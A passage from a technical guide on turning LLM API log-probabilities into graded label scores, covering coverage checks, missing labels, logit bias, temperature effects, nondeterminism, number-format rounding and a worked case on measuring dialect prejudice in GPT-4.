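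The methods differ in how they handle refusals. A model that is only instructed to answer with a label can still refuse. Structured Outputs also allows refusals, which OpenAI returns in a separate field, and the evaluator should count them. With a bias of 100 on the labels and a limit of one token, the model has to write a label even when it would otherwise have refused.

OpenAI also warns that a model may invent an answer to fit the schema if the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model what to return in that case. For a survey, the researcher could add a letter for "it depends" or "none of these". A letter is better than the phrase itself, which takes several tokens and shares its first word with many other replies. But mentioning the extra option changes the prompt and may change the relative probabilities of the original answers.

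The tester who ran the document experiment believes that, even when answers are unrestricted, OpenAI removes special tokens, such as the one that starts a call to an outside tool, and rescales the remaining probabilities before returning them. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the tester is right, the labels could appear to hold 99% of the probability when the model was quite likely to do something else. A safer check is to ask the question several times without any restriction and read the replies.

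### Comparing free and restricted answers

Kauf and colleagues compared free and restricted answers in three open models of about 7 billion parameters, each tested with and without instruction tuning. In the free condition, a model could write up to 20 tokens, and the researchers accepted a reply if it contained exactly one valid number. In the restricted condition, the decoder allowed only the numbers 1 and 2, or 1 to 7 for ratings. Accuracy was roughly the same in both conditions.

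This result is expected from the argument about log-odds if the models follow the instruction, because each number is a single token. But the test was not very sensitive. Two of the three models, Falcon and MPT, performed at chance level on every prompt, so they had little accuracy to lose. The researchers also measured only accuracy, which could stay the same while the strength of the models' preferences changed. The 2026 results on blocking are more informative because they compare whole distributions, and they show that restriction can do serious damage when an answer takes several tokens.

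### When a schema removes the log-probabilities

A schema may also prevent the evaluator from getting log-probabilities at all. In a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for an ordinary reply but an empty list when the request included a schema. The user had switched reasoning off, as OpenAI requires for log-probabilities. GPT-5.2 had the same problem, but the older GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities with a schema.

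OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the post or announced a fix, and no one seems to have published a test of the same combination on the GPT-6 models that allow log-probabilities. Evaluators can test it by sending the same question with and without a schema and counting the log-probabilities in each reply.

If the list is empty, the evaluator can drop the schema and rely on a clear instruction with single-token labels. The document test suggests that this can put nearly all the probability on the labels. Rescaling the returned probabilities then gives the same score that blocking would have given.

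## Turning a short list of log-probabilities into a graded score

When a model answers with a single-token label and the service returns a top-k list for that position, the evaluator can calculate a label score with simple arithmetic. The evaluator must also decide which tokens count as each label and what to assume about labels missing from the list, which is harder.

### The procedure

Suppose a model has to answer a question with A, B, C or D, and the service returns the five most likely first tokens of the reply. In the table, " A" starts with a space, so it is a different token from "A".

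| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | −0.70 | 0.497 | A |
| "B" | −1.20 | 0.301 | B |
| "The" | −2.60 | 0.074 | none |
| " A" | −2.90 | 0.055 | A |
| "C" | −4.00 | 0.018 | C |

The steps are as follows, with results calculated from unrounded figures.

1. Find the position where the model writes its answer. Here it is the first token of the reply.
2. Collect the top-k list at that position, with as many candidates as the service allows, and take the exponential of each log-probability to get a probability.
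3. Match tokens to labels. "The" is not a label, because the model could go on to write "The answer is A" or "The answer is B".
4. Add up the spelling and spacing variants of each label. "A" and " A" together give A a probability of 0.552. B has 0.301 and C has 0.018.
5. Compute the coverage, which is the total probability of the valid labels on the list: 0.552 + 0.301 + 0.018 = 0.871. The whole list, including "The", adds up to 0.945, so the other 0.055 belongs to tokens that the service did not return.
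6. Work out the highest probability that a missing label could have. The list is in order, so the token "D" cannot be more likely than "C", the last entry. It has at most 0.018.
7. Rescale by dividing each label's probability by the labels' total. If D has zero, A's score is 0.633. If D has its maximum of 0.018, the total rises to 0.889 and A's score falls to 0.620.
8. Report the log-odds together with the coverage. The log-odds of A over B are 0.61. For A over D the evaluator can only give a minimum, 3.4, because D's probability has an upper limit but no known value.

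The log-odds of A over B depend on step 4 and would be 0.50 without " A". D and the rescaling do not affect them.

A common mistake in step 7 is to apply softmax to the probabilities instead of dividing them by their sum. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) points out that some earlier work did this. Softmax is correct for log-probabilities because it exponentiates them before dividing by the sum. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials are all fairly close together, and softmax moves the scores towards equality. In the example, A's score would drop from 0.633 to 0.340, and D would get 0.196 despite not being on the list.

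### Finding the answer and matching it to a label

The first token of the reply is often not the answer. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to grade journal articles on the 1* to 4* scale that British universities use for research. One reply, "Score: 3*", had five tokens, and the grade was the fourth. At that position, the model gave log-probabilities of −0.003 to "3", −5.75 to "2" and −9.88 to "4".

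The only valid grade in the list for the first position was "3", with a log-probability of −7.38, or about 0.06%. A program that always read the first position would have rescaled that 0.06% to a score of 1.0 and reported complete certainty. Checking the coverage would catch the error, because coverage is 0.0006 at the first position and almost exactly 1 at the fourth.

Thelwall and Yang limited replies to five tokens and took the first grade they found. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies models that grade material containing images, looks for "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. If that fails, it looks for a digit near the word "score" or "rating", and then for the last such digit in the reply. Wang and colleagues also look for the requested format first, and otherwise use the latest position where valid ratings hold more than half the probability.

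Searching from the end can pick the wrong label, as in "A, not B", where the last label is the one the model rejected. Evaluators can mostly avoid this by asking for the label alone and keeping the reply short, but some replies will still contain no label. When that happens, *ReGround* (2026), in which a model judges whether a passage helps to address a peer reviewer's comment, repeats the request a fixed number of times and then marks the case as failed. Wang and colleagues record the lowest rating, or a tie if the model was choosing between two responses. For a study of preferences, it is better to count failures separately, since a low rating and a badly formatted reply mean different things.

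Matching tokens to labels also takes care, because different tokens can look the same when printed. In OpenAI's guide to log-probabilities, the two most likely tokens for a headline about a smartphone both print as "Technology", with log-probabilities of 0 and −18.75. They probably differ by a leading space. The service also returns each token's byte values, and a space has the value 32, so a program can tell the two tokens apart.

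For another headline, the list contains "Politics" and the fragment "Polit", which could be the start of "Politics" or "Political". At a log-probability of −16, the fragment makes no difference to the score, but one with several percent of the probability would change it. The evaluator should decide which fragments and spellings count before looking at the results, and use the same rule for every prompt.

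### How much coverage is enough

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They read the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them, as in the procedure above. They also checked coverage as a "necessary sanity check" that the rescaled figures are more than noise. The answer letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, and much more in models trained with human feedback.

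A 30% coverage threshold is low, because a label score at that level describes less than a third of what the model would write. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) set a much higher threshold in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*. They had seven models play games about shared resources, such as choosing how many tokens to take from a common pool, from 0 to 30, to find out how far a pre-filled number would shift a model's choice towards it. The service returned five candidates per position, and they flagged any result where the valid answers on the list held less than 0.90 of the probability. They excluded flagged results from any analysis that needed the full distribution and never filled in the missing values.

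The A-to-D example has a coverage of 0.871, so it would fail this test. Coverage can be low because the model gives probability to listed tokens that aren't labels or to tokens missing from the list. In the example, "The" has 0.074 and the unlisted tokens have 0.055. A longer list would reveal more of the 0.055, but even if every unlisted token were a label, the coverage would reach only 0.926. To raise it further, the evaluator would have to change the prompt, which could also change the log-odds.

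A strict threshold doesn't remove results at random. A five-place list can't hold more than five of the 31 permitted numbers, so a model that spreads its probability widely will fail the threshold, as Montero-Porras and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining results come disproportionately from cases in which the model had a clear favourite, and averaging them may overstate how certain the models are. An evaluator who uses a threshold should report how many results it removed, and from which models and prompts.

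The study obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 mini, although a user on OpenAI's forum had been unable to. Such failures may be temporary, or may depend on how the user sends the request.

Coverage is informative only if the service reports probabilities from the model's unconstrained distribution, because constrained decoding can make the labels' probabilities add up to 1 however unlikely the labels were before the constraint. Alves and Vermeersch avoided this problem by running their open model again over the finished reply without the constraint and using the probabilities from that pass. An evaluator can't do this with a closed service, but can send the same prompt without the constraint and compare the two lists of log-probabilities.

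A service might also rescale the listed probabilities so that they always add up to 1. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to protect exercises against cheating with AI, treats this as a reason to stop using the log-probabilities and count the model's written answers instead. The sum will be close to 1 whenever the model is nearly certain, but if it is exactly 1 even for prompts where the model is uncertain, the service is probably rescaling.

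Labels can be good answers even when their coverage is low, because a token's probability depends on how many other continuations compete with it, as Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. In their example, a small open model gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", even though the sentence is true, because dozens of other words would fit. After "A computer is an", the probability is about 170 times lower. Comparing the two prompts is informative even though both probabilities are tiny. An evaluator who uses an open-ended stem such as "This person is" should expect the same pattern.

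### Labels that are not on the list

Santurkar and colleagues also had to deal with missing labels, although OpenAI returned up to 100 log-probabilities per position at the time. Two facts limit how probable a missing token can be. It can't be more likely than the least likely token on the list, and it can't have more than the probability left over after adding up the whole list. The limit is the smaller of the two:

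p(missing token) ≤ min(smallest listed probability, 1 − sum of listed probabilities)

For "D" in the example, the limit is the smaller of 0.018 and 0.055. Santurkar and colleagues then treated the limit as the label's probability. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) did the same with lists of 20 tokens in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, which compared models' survey answers with those of people in 59 countries.

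The rule tends to overstate rare labels because it always gives them the highest probability they could have. It can also create a false effect when an evaluator compares prompts. Suppose "D" has a true probability of 0.0005 under two different prompts. If the last token on the list has a probability of 0.018 under the first prompt and 0.001 under the second, the filled-in value for "D" falls from 0.018 to 0.001, even though its true probability hasn't changed.

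The limit also applies to one token, while a label may have several. If " A" counts as A, then " D" should count as D, and it is missing too, as are " B" and " C". Four missing tokens at 0.018 each would come to 0.073, which is more than the 0.055 available, so together they can have at most 0.055. In general, the lowest possible score for label A is

p(A) / (C + m), where m = min(n × smallest listed probability, unseen probability)

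Here C is the coverage and n is the number of missing tokens that would count towards other labels. In the example this gives 0.552 / (0.871 + 0.055), or 0.596. If the evaluator allows for the variants with a leading space, A's score lies between 0.596 and 0.633. The lower bound in the procedure was 0.620 because it allowed only for the missing token "D".

Some researchers treat a missing label as a zero. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, has models answer 0 or 1 for each value. If the opposite label isn't among the top 20 tokens, it gives the chosen label a probability of 1.0. If only one of A and B is on the list, *ReGround* instead uses the log-probability of the token the model wrote, without rescaling. If A had a probability of 0.90 and B was missing, the first rule would give A a score of 1.0 and the second 0.90. Neither is the true label score,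 which depends on how much of the other 0.10 belongs to B.

A zero is still useful as a lower limit on a missing label's probability, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measurement. *Fighting Fire with Fire* interprets it as a lower limit, provided that the service hasn't rescaled the list. The value assigned to a missing label often has little effect on the label score. Raising D from zero to its upper limit of 0.018 lowers A's score by only 0.013. The effect on log-odds is much larger. The log-odds of A over D are 3.4 if D's probability is 0.018, 8.6 if it is 0.0001, and infinite if it is zero.

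A third option is to give every missing label the same small value. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* uses a log-probability of −11.5 (a probability of about 0.00001) for ratings outside the top 20 that Google returns for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This affected fewer than 0.5% of the Gemini results, and using −9 or −15 instead made no measurable difference to the study's conclusions. But a fixed value can be higher than the list allows. In Thelwall and Yang's example, the grade "1" is missing and the last token on the list has a log-probability of −19.6, so the probability of "1" is at most about three in a billion, thousands of times lower than 0.00001.

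Some studies divide the unseen probability equally among the missing labels, which gives a single number but not an upper or lower bound. The safest approach is to calculate the result twice, once with the missing labels at zero and once with them at the highest probability they could have. If the conclusion changes, the list is too short to settle the question.

### How logit bias once recovered a missing label

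Before OpenAI changed its service in March 2024, an evaluator could often find the exact probability of a missing label. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, sets out the algebra. It uses the odds of a token, which are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p / (1 − p). Adding a bias b to one token's logit multiplies that token's exponential by e^b and leaves all the others as they were, so its odds also rise by a factor of e^b. To undo the bias, the evaluator divides by the same factor:

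p / (1 − p) = e^(−b) × p′ / (1 − p′)

where p is the token's original probability and p′ is the one that the service returns with the bias in place.

Suppose the evaluator in the A-to-D example had added a bias of 5 to "D", and the service had returned "D" with a probability of 0.373. The biased odds are 0.373 / 0.627, or 0.595. Dividing by e^5 (about 148) gives original odds of 0.0040, and the original probability also rounds to 0.0040. If that token is the only one counted for D, A's score is 0.630, which is inside the earlier range of 0.620 to 0.633, and the log-odds of A over D are 4.9.

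The method assumes that the returned probabilities reflect the bias, as OpenAI's did before the change. Now "D" would stay off the list, and the formula would give badly wrong results for tokens that are on it. For example, "A", with a returned probability of 0.497 and a bias of 5, would appear to have an original probability of 0.007.

Even when the method worked, large biases caused trouble. They push p′ so close to 1 that 1 − p′ is lost to rounding. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* gives a more stable version that compares the biased token with an unbiased one, such as the model's favourite answer:

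log p = log p′ − b − log p′_ref + log p_ref

Here p_ref and p′_ref are the unbiased token's probabilities before and after the evaluator biases the other token. In the example, biasing "D" would lower the log-probability of "A" from −0.70 to −1.16, and "D" would then have a log-probability of −0.99. The formula gives −0.99 − 5 + 1.16 − 0.70 = −5.53, which is again a probability of about 0.0040.

To test whether the algebra applies to any other service that accepts a logit bias and returns log-probabilities, the evaluator can send the same prompt with and without a large bias on a listed token. If the token's returned log-probability stays the same, the service leaves the bias out of the values it returns.

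### Answers with more than one digit

Some tokenizers treat "23" as a single token, while others split it into "2" and "3". In the second case, Montero-Porras and colleagues calculate its probability from two positions:

p(23) = p("2" first) × p("3" next | "2" first)

They count "2" as the answer 2 only if the reply ends there, which keeps it separate from 20 or 23.

In an invented example, the probabilities at the first position are 0.60 for "2" and 0.35 for "1", and the model writes "2". At the next position they are 0.70 for "3", 0.20 for "0" and 0.05 for the end of the reply. The answer 23 then has a probability of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, 20 has 0.12 and 2 has 0.03. The evaluator can't divide the 0.35 for "1" among 1, 10, 11 and so on, because the service returned no list for what would have followed "1". The coverage from this reply is 0.57.

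An evaluator with open weights can solve this problem by adding "1" to the text and reading the probabilities of the next token. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4o when they asked for marks for two responses in a single reply. The second mark depended on the first, so covering every combination would have required a separate run for each possible first mark. They used only the distribution of the second mark after the most likely first one. In the two-digit example, an evaluator could also sample replies at temperature 1 until one starts with "1", which would happen about a third of the time.

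Decimal grades are worse because they usually span several tokens. If a model grades something 3.8, the evaluator learns little from the probability of "3" as the first token. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) adds that tokenizers may split 3.85 in more than one way. It has the model choose among a few single-token ratings instead, then averages those ratings, weighted by their probabilities, to get a fractional grade.

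### Averages on a rating scale

On a scale such as 1 to 5, the order of the labels matters, and the evaluator can combine their scores into an expected value:

expected rating = Σ r × score(r)

where the sum runs over every rating r. Suppose a list for one essay gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "3" 0.30, "I" 0.08 and "5" 0.07. The coverage is 0.87, and the expected rating is

(4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.07) / 0.87 = 3.25 / 0.87 = 3.74

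Without the division by 0.87, the result would be 3.25, as if the model had put 13% of its probability on a rating of zero. The formula in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) omits this division. It also reads down the list from the top and stops at the first token that isn't a number, so in this example it would stop at "I", miss the "5", and give 2.90, which is below every rating on the list. The error is negligible when the ratings hold nearly all the probability, but it grows as their share falls. A prompt that made the model more likely to start with words instead of a rating would therefore lower the score, even if the model's preferences among the ratings stayed the same.

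Missing ratings at the far end of the scale can change the expected rating the most. The list above leaves out 0.05 of the probability. If all of it belonged to "1", the expected rating would be 3.59 instead of 3.74.

Averaging also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 means as much as moving from 4 to 5. And it gives the same score of 3 to a model that puts all its probability on 3 and a model that splits it evenly between 1 and 5. Reporting the spread as well as the average distinguishes these cases.

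In tests of automated grading, the probability-weighted average grade has mostly done better than the single most likely grade. Thelwall and Yang ran the largest test, with 96,800 articles from the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. The assessors had destroyed the grades of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's grades with the average grade of each article's department. Probability-weighted grades matched those averages best in 24 of 34 fields, and those 24 fields contained 98% of the articles. They did only slightly better than the researchers' usual method, in which the model could discuss the article before grading it. The most likely grade from the new, shorter prompt did worse than the usual method, so the gain came from using the probabilities, not from changing the prompt.

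Wang and colleagues found that averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark of paired responses from 84.0% to 88.0% when the model rated each response without giving an explanation. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) used OpenAI's log-probabilities to grade companies' climate disclosures, and the weighted grades separated companies on an "A List" from the others more clearly. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches across several models and datasets. Averaging usually did better, but no single range of ratings was reliably the best.

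The same idea works with only two labels. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a response was suitable and used the label score for "Yes" to choose between two responses. In their example, a correct program scored 0.67 and a faulty version 0.35. With Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, this method picked the human-preferred response 77.7% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the model wrote out a rating of up to 5. Much of the difference probably arises because the written ratings were often tied. The two methods also used different prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the probabilities themselves helped.

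Nearly all of these tests measure whether the scores rank items correctly, and a model can do that while scoring everything too high or too low. Thelwall and Yang didn't measure the accuracy of the grades, because ChatGPT uses a narrower range than human experts. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* used 11 open models, with many combinations of prompt and scoring method, to rate interviews for symptoms of depression. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked the participants about equally well, but at the standard cut-off Qwen would flag 24% of people and Mistral 80%.

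Averaging did not remove the problem. The 44 combinations that the study's author considered clinically defensible all used digits and expected values, yet two of them picked at random still disagreed 31% of the time about whether to flag a participant. An evaluator can compare expected ratings from the same model, prompt and scale, but needs some cases with known answers before treating a 3.74 from one model as higher than a 3.5 from another.

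## What temperature zero fixes and what still varies

At temperature zero, the decoder takes the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. Repeating a question at this setting shows which label is ahead, but not by how much. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.55 and "disagree" 0.45. A hundred repetitions should all produce "agree", as they would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. The log-probabilities from a single reply are −0.598 and −0.799, so the log-odds are only 0.20, which is close to a tie.

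Temperature zero is still useful when other tokens come before the label. In Thelwall and Yang's "Score: 3*" example, a higher temperature might have produced a different opening, which could have changed the probabilities at the grade. Greedy decoding removes this variation, but it follows only one path. If a model writes a sentence of reasoning first, "agree" might have a probability of 0.98 after the most likely sentence, even though many other sentences it could have written would lead to "disagree".

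### Before or after temperature

A service can compute log-probabilities from the model's logits before or after dividing them by the temperature. An evaluator needs to know which, because near temperature zero, dividing first gives the top token almost all the probability and leaves no graded score.

OpenAI's reference page doesn't specify whether log-probabilities are computed before or after temperature is applied, but its models behave as if they are computed before. OpenAI's guide to log-probabilities runs its headline classifier at temperature zero, yet "Sports" still gets a small share of the probability. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo rate metaphors at temperature zero. For "Evolution is a lottery", the ratings 2, 3 and 1 had probabilities of 0.768, 0.195 and 0.037.

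*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* provides a stronger test. It rescaled OpenAI's log-probabilities to predict how much the models' ratings would vary at other temperatures. For the smallest OpenAI models in the study, the predictions closely matched the variation in 50 written answers per question, collected at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The study's standard temperature was 0.1, so if the returned log-probabilities had already been scaled by it, the gaps between them would have been ten times too wide.

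These tests all used models older than GPT-5. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explains how to request log-probabilities from Gemini, but not whether Google applies the temperature before calculating them. Companies that host open models may differ on this. vLLM, a program for running such models, by default returns log-probabilities calculated before temperature is applied, but whoever runs the server can set it to return those calculated afterwards.

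An evaluator can find out by sending the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and comparing the gap between two tokens. If the gap stays about the same, the service computes log-probabilities before temperature. If it doubles, the service computes them afterwards, and the evaluator has to undo the scaling:

log-odds at T = 1 equal T × returned log-odds

This works because temperature acts on log-probabilities the same way it acts on logits, an identity that Mattei and Loureiro (2026) discuss in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. At T = 0.5, the 0.55–0.45 pair would come back as 0.599 and 0.401, with log-odds of 0.40, and multiplying those log-odds by 0.5 gives 0.20 again. Raising each label's returned probability to the power T and dividing by the sum of the results corrects the label scores directly.

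Correcting the coverage is harder, because converting a token's own probability to another temperature requires the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary, as *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) points out, and a top-k list has at most 20. If a service applies temperature before it computes log-probabilities, the original probabilities can't be recovered from output at temperature zero. With such a service, the evaluator should therefore use T = 1, ideally with the label as the first token.

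### Why identical requests give different numbers

Even with a fixed prompt and temperature, the log-probabilities can change from one request to the next. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits after each operation, so the order of additions can affect a sum. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers at every layer, so small rounding differences can reach the logits.

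Outputs can still vary at temperature zero because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers, which can change the result. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, which a customer can't see or control. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that a more common explanation, that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests normally produces exactly the same results.

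Large services also spread requests over many machines, which may have different hardware or software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that the output depended on the combination. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced this variation a lot, but they take twice the memory.

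### How large the differences are

Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

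This is reassuring for an evaluator whose label is the first token, but the probabilities can change even when the text is identical. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured those changes in four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other requests and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities were less than 0.01 percentage points apart, but for about 1%, the range reached 5 points.

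Most of the stable tokens had probabilities near zero. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, where two closely matched labels would be. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, so the difference comes from softmax. For two labels, a small change in the log-odds changes the label score by approximately

change in score ≈ score × (1 − score) × change in log-odds

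A change of 0.1 in the log-odds moves a score of 0.50 by 0.025, but a score of 0.99 by only 0.001. An evaluator who reports log-odds should therefore expect noise even when the model is nearly certain. If a label's score averages 0.52 and varies over a range of 0.05, it will sometimes fall below 0.50, and the answer at temperature zero will change.

The variation also grew with batch size, while the type of GPU made little difference. But Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single GPU, and they expect more variation when a model runs on several.

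OpenAI's customers have reported differences ranging from tiny to very large. In *Possible bug?*, a forum thread about an older completion model, a user asked ten times for the token after "My favorite food is". The log-probability of " pizza" was −3.294 in the first call and −3.300 in the other nine. The log-odds of " pizza" over " a" changed by only 0.006.

In *Non-deterministic probabilities for first generated token in chat.completion?*, a user of a later chat model reported that the probability of "No" ranged from 51% to 97% for the same prompt, with the temperature and random seed fixed. In log-odds of "No" against everything else, that is a range of 0.04 to 3.48. The variation is far larger than Fu and colleagues measured, so rounding on one machine probably doesn't explain it. This is only one report, but an evaluator who made a single call could have described the model as either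 undecided or almost certain.

### Coarse number formats

Rounding can also limit how small a difference the log-probabilities can show. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) worked out which number format several closed models use for their logits. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use FP32, a 32-bit format with very fine steps. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16, a 16-bit format with much coarser steps.

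A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at a position. The researchers therefore look for a constant that, added back to all 20 log-probabilities, turns each one into a number that BF16 can store. If the logits had finer precision than BF16, all 20 would be extremely unlikely to match by chance.

The steps in BF16 get wider as numbers get larger, from 0.0625 for logits between 8 and 16 to 0.125 for logits between 16 and 32. Suppose two labels have logits of around 20 and true log-odds of 0.20, as in the 0.55–0.45 example. After rounding, the difference between the logits must be a multiple of 0.125, so the service will report log-odds of 0.125 or 0.25, which correspond to scores of 0.53 and 0.56. A true split of 0.51–0.49 has log-odds of 0.04 and would appear as either an exact tie or 0.53–0.47.

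Rounding can create false effects as well as hide real ones. If a small change to the prompt pushes one logit past a rounding boundary, the log-odds jump by 0.125, even though the underlying change may be much smaller. If no logit crosses a boundary, the evaluator sees no change.

The steps are sometimes visible in the returned values. In another forum thread, *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, the top token at one position has a log-probability of 0 and the alternatives have −22.375, −26.0 and −30.4375, all multiples of 0.0625. An evaluator can look for the same pattern by subtracting the top token's log-probability from each of the others. This is worth doing for GPT-6 models, since Zhang and colleagues name no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4.1.

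Averaging repeated calls can recover some of the lost detail, but only if their results differ. If four calls return a gap of 0.125 and six return 0.25, the average is 0.20. If every call returns 0.25, the average is 0.25 no matter how many calls the evaluator makes.

### Detecting silent model changes

A service may also change the model itself, or the machines and software that run it, without telling customers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap test for this. The evaluator sends a fixed prompt, which can be as short as the letter "x", several times on each of two dates and requests one token of output. The next step is to average each token's log-probability on each date and calculate

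S = average over tokens of |mean on date 1 − mean on date 2|

Some difference between the two dates is normal, so the evaluator randomly reassigns the calls to the two dates many times and recalculates S each time. If these values are rarely as large as the original S, the service has probably changed.

In tests on five open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training using ten calls before the change and ten after. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions.

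Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 models and services every hour, for more than four months in total, and found 37 suspected changes. 34 of them affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked, but found two across four Microsoft Azure services, including one in GPT-4o. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

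OpenAI's models may have changed even though no changes were flagged. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and far outside its recent range. A shift of 1.0 in a log-probability changes the probability by a factor of 2.7, so an update could substantially alter a close label score without being flagged.

### What to record

OpenAI has deprecated two tools for reproducing results: a seed for random choices and a fingerprint that identified the configuration of its servers. It also says of the seed that "Determinism is not guaranteed", so evaluators have to measure the variation themselves.

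For each score, researchers should record the exact model version, the date and time, the company that provided access, the settings and the full prompt. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns that a single extra space can change the output. Restrictions on the same model can also differ by provider. Chauvin and colleagues found that in September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, a reseller, but not through OpenAI's own service.

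Evaluators should also repeat each request and report the mean and spread of the log-odds. In the example with four values of 0.125 and six of 0.25, the mean is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.065 and the standard error of the mean is about 0.02. If a second prompt has a similar spread and a mean of 0.23, ten calls for each prompt are too few to tell the two apart, but they would be enough if the second mean were 0.40.

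That calculation assumes the calls are independent, but ten calls in the same minute may all reach the same machine under the same load. Spreading them over several hours or days gives a more realistic estimate. Alternating between the prompts being compared also helps, because if all the calls for one prompt came first, a model update before the calls for the other could look like an effect of the wording. Sending a fixed control prompt in each session makes such an update easier to spot.

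## A worked case, measuring dialect prejudice in GPT-4

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4's predictions about people depend on whether they speak African American English (AAE) or Standardized American English (SAE). The test combined single-token labels, logit bias and a short top-k list. The study also covered 11 other models, most of them small and open. GPT-4 was the hardest to score because OpenAI's service returned only the five most likely tokens. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), explains how the researchers worked around this limit.

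### Texts, prompts and adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. They used tweets instead of recordings. One dataset has 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into SAE. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be". Neither version mentions race, so any difference in the predictions should come from the dialect. A second dataset has 2,000 unpaired tweets. It gives less control but is more realistic, because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things.

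The researchers put each tweet into nine prompts that stop where an adjective should come. Six are variations on "A person who says … tends to be", and in the other three the adjective describes "he", "she" or "they". Using several prompts reduces the effect of any one wording.

The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans chose the words that best described an ethnic group. The original list has 84 adjectives, but only 37 were single tokens in the vocabulary of every model. They include "intelligent", "lazy", "loyal" and "musical".

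For most models, the researchers could read the probability of all 37 adjectives. With the paired tweets, they divided each adjective's probability after the AAE version by its probability after the SAE version, took the logarithm of this ratio, and averaged the results over all the pairs. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE. This association score compares one label after two prompts, whereas the log-odds used so far compare two labels after one prompt.

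### Scoring 37 adjectives from a list of five

For GPT-4, the researchers used logit bias to confine the output to the 37 adjectives, so that their probabilities added up to 1. They kept the five probabilities that the service returned and divided the remainder equally among the other 32 adjectives. If the five total 0.92, each of the others gets

(1 − 0.92) / 32 = 0.0025

This value can't exceed the lowest probability on the list, because it is the average of 32 values that are all at or below that probability. But an adjective that just missed the list gets the same value as one that GPT-4 would almost never choose.

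The researchers also changed the score. For GPT-4 they added up an adjective's probabilities over all the texts in each dialect before taking the logarithm:

score(x) = log [ Σ p(x | AAE text) / Σ p(x | SAE text) ]

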